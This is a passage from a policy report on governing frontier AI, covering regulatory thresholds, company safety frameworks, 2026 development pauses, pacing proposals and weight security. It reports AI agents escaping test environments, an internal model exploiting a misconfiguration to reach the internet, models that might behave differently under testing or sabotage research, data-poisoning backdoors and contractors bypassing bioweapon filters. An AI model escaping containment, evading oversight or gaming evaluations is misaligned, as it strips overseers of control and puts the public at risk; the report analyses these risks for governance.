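The biological model is harder to regulate because the EU and the American states cover only general models. Training it with more computation would not bring it under their rules. President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the university's model.

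The system test gives the best results in the table but is the least practical as a trigger. Someone has to know that a system exists, and skilled people must then test it in a realistic setting. Nobody could do this for every product built on a general model. A workable law would therefore use a simple measure, such as spending or computation, to identify the companies that must report and admit testers, and use the test results to decide what further duties they have. It would also need a power like the Commission's to add exceptional cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers of this kind worth studying, including one that covers a company's whole operation once it has trained a single very large model.

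### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments cannot supervise a frontier developer directly because none is headquartered in their territory. Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, had done by 30 July 2026. They call these jurisdictions "AI middle-powers", meaning that they influence how people use AI although the leading models come from the United States and China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere develop general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither had trained one above 10²⁶ operations.

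Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions studied had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, testing or verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Precise definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least legal effect.

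Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many governments had set up bodies to study models, but almost none could act on what they found. Prohibitions targeted uses of AI systems almost four times as often as capabilities. Use-based rules are therefore still the norm in these jurisdictions, even where official documents discuss general-purpose AI.

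Schwab and colleagues left out military rules and companies' voluntary commitments, so the survey does not cover everything that restrains developers. They used AI to extract much of the material, although outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. Some classification errors are likely, but they would have to be very large to change the finding about binding law.

It is also unclear how much a middle power could achieve with a binding trigger of its own. Schwab and colleagues describe policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that these governments have little hope of constraining American developers and should concentrate on how companies deploy AI at home. Other researchers disagree about whether EU rules will affect models sold elsewhere. A developer can write extra documents for European customers and sell the same model everywhere, which limits the EU's influence. But if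 the code of practice leads a developer to make the model itself safer, customers elsewhere will probably get the safer model too, because maintaining separate versions would be expensive.

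## Safety commitments and speed limits set in advance

Few governments have binding rules for models that a developer has not yet released, so the main limits on those models are developers' own promises. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if its models acquire certain dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR itself in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first framework that September, and twelve developers had one by the time of the survey. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one.

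These frameworks resemble dormant rules because they require little until a test result triggers them. But the companies that write them can also change them, and in 2026 two of the leading developers did so or began to. Some researchers and executives now want governments to set a legal speed limit on AI development.

### How a framework works

A developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and applies safeguards or stops work when a model reaches the threshold.

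OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for choosing which abilities get thresholds. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and something people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI applies thresholds to three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself.

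Requiring that testers can measure an ability excludes some of the most worrying ones. OpenAI sets no thresholds for a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards or to behave differently in tests than in real conditions, and instead places both in a research category. OpenAI has planned responses to both, but any framework that depends on tests will be weakest against a model that can defeat those tests.

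The tests also have to give some warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. The company's testers try to give the model the tools and extra computation that outsiders are likely to add. When a model crosses a threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and plans a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may simply move the threshold.

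### One threshold, from definition to decision

OpenAI's threshold for hacking is the best example, because a model reached it in 2026. The framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by running a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

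OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had done so.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. All its earlier models had been High at most. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every run in which the model worked as an agent. It also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet these controls, and said government agencies and safety groups would help with testing. By then, agents in OpenAI's tests had escaped from their test environments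 at least three times in three weeks, including in the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards.

OpenAI cited that break-in and the early evidence about Astra in an 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20% more computation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

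On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It launched Astra to the public within ten days.

The threshold did much of what it was meant to do. OpenAI slowed down because of a test result before any customer had used the model, and it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But read strictly, the April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt all further development until it had set a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and it launched the model less than five weeks after the first warning. One could argue that the new controls were the missing standard, so the condition for a halt no longer applied. Outsiders cannot easily settle the point, because OpenAI defined the threshold, wrote the standard and decided when it had met that standard.

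### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its version 2, the oldest of the three texts.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abilities that do not exist yet** | Has thresholds for them; asks for a "strong argument" that risk is low | Has thresholds for them; halts development until it has set safeguards | Has thresholds for them; may choose safeguards when a model gets there |
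| **Internal deployment** | Publishes a risk analysis of unusually risky internal models | Requires safeguards during development at Critical, and for large-scale internal use at High in hacking | Reviews "high-risk" internal use for automated research and misalignment only |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

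All three companies have planned for AI that could take over AI research, which no model can yet do unaided. They have been much less specific about what they would do if that happened. Anthropic used to list the controls for each future level, but found such lists too rigid. OpenAI's plan is the strictest on paper, because it requires work to stop until the safeguards are in place.

A framework also covers only the dangers its developer thought to include. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none specifically for hacking. Its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was therefore discretionary.

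Internal deployment remains the least settled of the three points. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, because it believes background checks and access controls are enough for its own staff. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days, by which time employees may have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, covers internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

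In all three frameworks the decision stays inside the company, so they differ less on who decides than the table suggests. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, calls the company's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as risky. Outsiders must review the company's risk report only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic accepts that this is not ideal, and writes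 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough.

### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pledge

Anthropic's first framework made a much firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

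Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the pledge.

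Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have passed its threshold for automated research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In a close race between companies that do not trust each other, neither promise would require it to delay.

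The argument about rivals is sound but limited, and the other two companies also allow themselves exceptions based on what rivals do. Google DeepMind may accept a release partly because other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without one, as long as it announces the change and stays more cautious than the competitor. Each company can therefore use the others' conduct as an excuse. A law that bound all of them would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

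### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, a few weeks after Astra's launch, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, explains that an internal model had exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI describes cases of that quality as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

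It set out the resulting system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order. In the Medicare case, that would have taken longer than the halt itself.

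On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

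In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of AI development, estimated how much the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods, and because its competitors have not stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security.

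These episodes are too few to show how a company would behave under heavy pressure, but they suggest that a framework's wording is a poor guide to what the company that wrote it will do. OpenAI had a written duty to halt and only partly carried it out. Nine months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run. All the pauses were short, each company chose when to resume, and none has yet had to stop for a year while a rival moved ahead.

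### Proposals to slow or stop

The broadest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with politicians, military figures and religious leaders with very different views. They could all sign partly because the statement is so short. It gives no test for superintelligence and does not specify who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

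In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is closer to planning than to a rule such as a ban, since governments would gain the ability to slow development and decide later whether to use it.

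OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same direction, though less definitely. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. Two days before that report, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In October the company wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon.

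Amodei's proposals are more specific. Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) describes the central one as a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic is already trying a version in which staff wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei also wants developers to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run if a model was too capable for its safeguards. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train. To prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure, which the voluntary federal scheme lacks.

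Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement, a step back from the mandatory rules Lehane had asked for in September.

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its researchers set out four options for the United States, which they describe as the product of about a week's work:

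- **A temporary pause.** Companies could not improve their best models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computation on serving outside customers.
- **Fixed shares of computation.** At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which companies would have to publish.
- **A limit on which models may do AI research.** Companies could use a model for this only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months.
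- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and move towards the last, choosing only one of the two in the middle. In principle, they prefer the cap on risk because it rewards a company for finding a safer method, even an inefficient one. Their example is a cap of 1% per month on the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which adds up to more than 11% over a year. Any such number would be hard to choose and harder to enforce because risk estimates for unprecedented events are so unreliable. They acknowledge that such subjective assessments leave room for government incompetence or abuse.

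### What a waiting period would achieve

Anthropic waits 14 days, while Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months, and the difference matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example, research has four stages, and completing each one doubles the speed of the work. Suppose the doubling comes from a new model, which the developer must wait to use, and that it meanwhile works with the best model it is allowed to use.

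| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months | 0.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 14 days | 3 months | 1.75 months | 1 month | 0.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

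A 14-day wait adds little more than three weeks in total, but its effect grows as research speeds up, from nothing in the first stage to well over half of the fourth stage's original length. A short wait therefore does little harm while progress is steady and starts to constrain research only if progress accelerates. This is useful in a rule that legislators must write before they know which will happen. The nine-month wait cancels the acceleration entirely in this example, but it would do far more harm than the short wait if progress did not accelerate, because researchers would have to work with outdated tools for no benefit.

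Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, accepts short delays to finish safety tests. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because customers' use would not show what a model might do with access to a laboratory's own research tools. He is right about that, but a waiting period also gives evaluators and governments time to respond, even if the public learns nothing about the model from using it.

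### Whether anyone can define self-improvement

Lorica asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a programmer used a coding agent to improve part of a training system, or if the agent ran the experiments and picked the best results. He writes that without an enforceable definition, it is unclear what a ban would prohibit. Lehane says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, although AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. A ban on the fully autonomous kind would therefore prohibit nothing at present, while a ban on all AI assistance would stop much of the ordinary work at these companies.

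The companies' own thresholds show how much the definition matters. Anthropic reaches its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In its example, developers use three times as much computation in a year and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or the ability to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If both thresholds were measured from 2024, and AI cut the time per generation from 20 weeks to eight, the company would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

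Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might continue. But if a chip shortage was offsetting the acceleration, progress could double soon after the shortage ended, and the company would have had no reason to prepare.

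The objection is therefore strong against a ban on self-improvement or superintelligence as such, but weaker against the waiting period, which depends on a model's age and not on how much it contributes. Someone must still decide what counts as AI research, and a developer that constantly adjusts its models could dispute when each one finished training. Fixed shares of computation avoid the need to define self-improvement, but they slow safe and dangerous research alike. According to Parekh, this is why Amodei, who considered limits on computation in September, now prefers capability thresholds, which reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh adds that a cap on computation would also face stronger commercial opposition because it would directly reduce demand for chips.

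### Whether rivals would gain

If only one company slows down, its rivals gain. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its pledge. National rules would solve the problem among American companies, but they might let China take the lead.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train models partly on the outputs of American ones, and could also steal weights and methods. If the best American models were less capable, there would be less to copy. This is plausible, but copying is unlikely to account for all Chinese progress. If it accounts for half and American companies stop for six months, Chinese developers would still advance by about three months, so an American lead of eight months would shrink to five. A short domestic pause might be acceptable on those figures, but a pause of a year and a half would use up the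 lead.

How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on what its lead is for. An American company that is eight months ahead but cannot secure its weights has a smaller advantage than it appears to, and a pause spent on security might protect more of the lead than it uses up. Lifland and colleagues see domestic rules as a first step and would move to an international agreement as soon as possible. The objection about rivals is a good reason to keep unilateral limits short, and also a reason to negotiate, because China's developers would face the same temptation if they were ahead.

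### Whether anyone could check

A complete pause would be the easiest limit to verify within one country. If a company must use all its chips to serve customers, auditors can compare the computation it reports with the customers' records. Fixed shares of computation for safety research are harder to check, because a company could label ordinary research as safety work. Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish the code and results of whatever it counts as safety research, with few exceptions. It would then gain little from mislabeling valuable research, because its competitors could read the results.

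Even so, fixed shares might allow more than they seem to. The suggested figures leave 5% of computation unrestricted, so a company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them freely, about three times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The AI Futures Project's own estimate of the Anthropic delay points to the same weakness, since research continued there on a smaller scale. A rule meant to slow progress has to cover everyday experiments as well as the largest training runs, and there are far more experiments to inspect.

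Amodei proposes outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, modeled on the officials who supervise banks from inside. Anthropic has already given METR's researchers this kind of access. Lorica supports the idea but doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand the systems. He also warns against copying the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Evaluators would need income that does not depend on the goodwill of the companies they inspect.

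None of this would work across borders without the other government's consent. American auditors cannot enter a Chinese laboratory without permission, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or running one for customers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help developing the tools for an international slowdown. Until governments have such tools, a treaty would rest largely on trust.

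## Protecting models from theft and tampering

Limiting how fast a developer may proceed does little good if a rival can steal the developer's best model. Theft is also the danger that use-based rules fit worst, because someone who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities, regardless of the use it was sold for, without the filters and monitors that run on the maker's computers.

The thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which is most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens, about 750 million words, for $5,000 or less.

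Rules against theft have to be based on what a model can do. Suppose a bank uses a small model to score loans, and a shop uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about its opening hours. The EU AI Act treats the bank's model as high-risk and imposes few duties on the shop's chatbot. But a thief could do little with the bank's model except score loans, while the model behind the chatbot may be able to find software flaws or help with virology. The harm from tampering, by contrast, depends partly on where people use the altered model, so a hidden fault matters more in a power station than in a shop.

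### What attackers want

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. Few people need to read them directly, and they are so large that engineers can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, copying would take about six months, but the connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens of output a second, which is plenty for a research team. A service with millions of customers needs a much faster connection, so its weights are harder to protect.

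Training methods are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass it on, and a one-megabit connection would carry a page of notes in a fraction of a second. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that each researcher knows only the parts they need.

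*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would also protect the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. An attacker who slips altered documents into the training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, without stealing anything. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation of it. The draft standard would quarantine outside data until software and people had checked it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

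### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each one. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop attackers in the first three classes. With the help of 32 experts, RAND also listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Eight of them are probably feasible only for states.

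The table combines RAND's attacker classes with measures from the 2024 study, the later work on training methods, and the draft standard for level 5.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as updated software |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The established practices of a well-run company |
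| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, controls on insiders |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, separate supply chains |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, shielded buildings, two people for every sensitive task |

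The first two levels require little more than ordinary good practice. Going further is disruptive, as Anthropic found when it strengthened its defences in spring 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused work on most new features and took some researchers off model training. It also cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

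Level 5 of the draft standard would require companies to keep the weights in enclaves, each within a single building, where only approved code could run. Companies would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might prevent them from training one model across several sites. Suitable chips are also lacking. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and that chip makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

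Such buildings and chips take years to plan. The task force behind the draft wants developers to start now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could move to level 5 within six months of deciding to. This is much like a dormant rule, but for construction. The case for acting early is unusually strong because a company cannot build a shielded data centre in the weeks after a worrying test result.

### How secure developers are now

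On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). If the rating is right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not a capable state.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws. It also acknowledged that no frontier developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026),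 a commentary on the document, complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3", a standard on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.

Two smaller incidents also suggest weaknesses. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few Anthropic contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

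The contractors did not take any weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The case shows why weights need stronger protection than access does, since a developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can cancel an access key. It also shows that someone can misuse a model without stealing it, so a company that guarded only its weights would have missed the problem.

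### Section 1513, step by step

The US Congress addressed AI theft in Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The framework will cover the systems' weights, source code, training data and methods, and will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the systems under contract.

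Section 1513 requires security proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. Section 1533 of the same act, by contrast, bases the department's assessments on how a system is used. If the army bought a frontier model to plan canteen menus, the assessment could be light, but Section 1513 would still call for strong protection because a thief would get the whole model.

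The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category for government computers used in areas such as intelligence, weapons and military command.

The secretary must weigh slower development and deployment against the reduction in risk. The requirements should also fit each contractor's role as far as feasible, so a company that only hosts a model may face different requirements from the company that trained it.

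Congress told the department to extend its existing cybersecurity schemes as far as feasible, including the certification it uses for contractors. Where feasible, extra requirements for the most capable AI should also work for all the department's other software, with AI-specific components if necessary.

Congress's last instruction counts against a wholly separate security regime for AGI, and the draft standard for level 5 supports that position. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an addition to a general catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An intelligence agency would already know most of the draft's measures, such as vetting, shielded rooms and isolated networks. AI needs some new ones, including data limits based on the size of a model's weights and checks for poisoned training material. A separate regime would have to repeat all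 the familiar measures to add these few.

Section 1513 covers only what the department acquires. It does not cover a developer's next model, still in training, which may be a more valuable target than the one it has sold. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues that procurement rules give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. That might benefit a company's other models, but the company could instead isolate the department's copy and change nothing else.

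There is little public evidence of progress on the framework. Congress required a status update to its defence committees by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the work. The update goes to Congress and not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the work has got. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming. The department's stated preference for speed suggests that it may put avoiding delay ahead of security.

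Two other sections of the act could help. Section 1512 gave the department until mid-June to adopt a security policy for its own AI, and until 31 August to report to Congress on the remaining gaps, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers without a defence contract could use that guidance, though it would not by itself oblige them to.

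### Open weights, imitation and insiders

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep them from attackers. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that, and says the decision to publish should depend partly on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Open models also affect how much a thief gains by stealing a closed one. If the best open model is eight months behind the leading closed model, stealing the closed model saves an attacker roughly eight months.

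That gap may be shrinking. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open weights is helping it catch up with the United States. Developers should therefore focus protection on their newest models and relax it for each model as open ones match its capabilities. Even a lead of a few months can be worth protecting, because defenders can use that time to fix the flaws that a new model finds.

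Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, does not require access to the weights. Even level 5 weight protection would therefore not prevent it while the model was available to customers. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US security agencies say companies based in China use distillation on American frontier models.

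A developer can block accounts that ask a suspicious number of questions, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop. An imitation trained on a model's answers is usually worth less than the stolen weights, since it learns only what the answers reveal and the copier must pay to train it. It may be enough for a rival company, but a spy agency that wants a particular dangerous ability would probably prefer the original model.

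RAND's experts disagreed about some of the more exotic attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A foreign state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Two-person rules make it harder for a disloyal employee to act alone, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company's background checks could ever be thorough enough for level 5.

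They also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer. Many defences against spies also work against such a model, though background checks do not. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed that developers cannot rely on a model to respect a boundary they have forgotten to enforce.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

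Strong security also means fewer people know what a developer is doing. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect possible restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions could keep out independent safety researchers as well as spies, and make it easier for a few executives or officials to hide misuse.

The danger grows if developers keep their best models to themselves. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of frontier models' value to come from automated research inside the company and less from customers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic warns that very rapid progress could change power structures "both within and between nations", and gives the example of an authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead. Such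 a regime could gain that lead through theft, but secrecy could give a similar advantage to whoever controls the leading company or to officials who control its work.

Publishing weights would spread that power most directly, and supporters of open models reasonably object to leaving the technology with a handful of companies. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses two open letters, one of which stressed the importance of open-weight models. But publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities would spread those abilities just as widely, and nobody could reverse it.

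A better approach for such models is to keep less secret. Weights need protection, but most test results, incident reports and rules about who may use a model do not. Vetted inspectors could work inside the secure area and publish their conclusions. Two-person rules also help, since they make it harder for an executive to alter a model secretly. Training methods are more difficult to handle, because an inspector who understands a method well enough to judge it could also pass it on.

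### How far governments should step in

The main argument for government involvement is that developers cannot reach level 5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms lack the secure sites and counterintelligence support that level 5 requires. Companies can recruit people with the right experience, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. But hiring former intelligence officers does not give a company their agency's legal powers or access to its current secrets.

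*AI Security Priorities* adds that companies have too little reason to pay for stronger security. Suppose it costs a developer $2 billion and prevents expected losses of $1 billion to the company and $5 billion to everyone else. The country would gain $4 billion overall, but the company would lose $1 billion. Government advice cannot remove that loss, but a subsidy could offset it, or a law could require the company to spend the money anyway. Faisal quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying in the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should have to.

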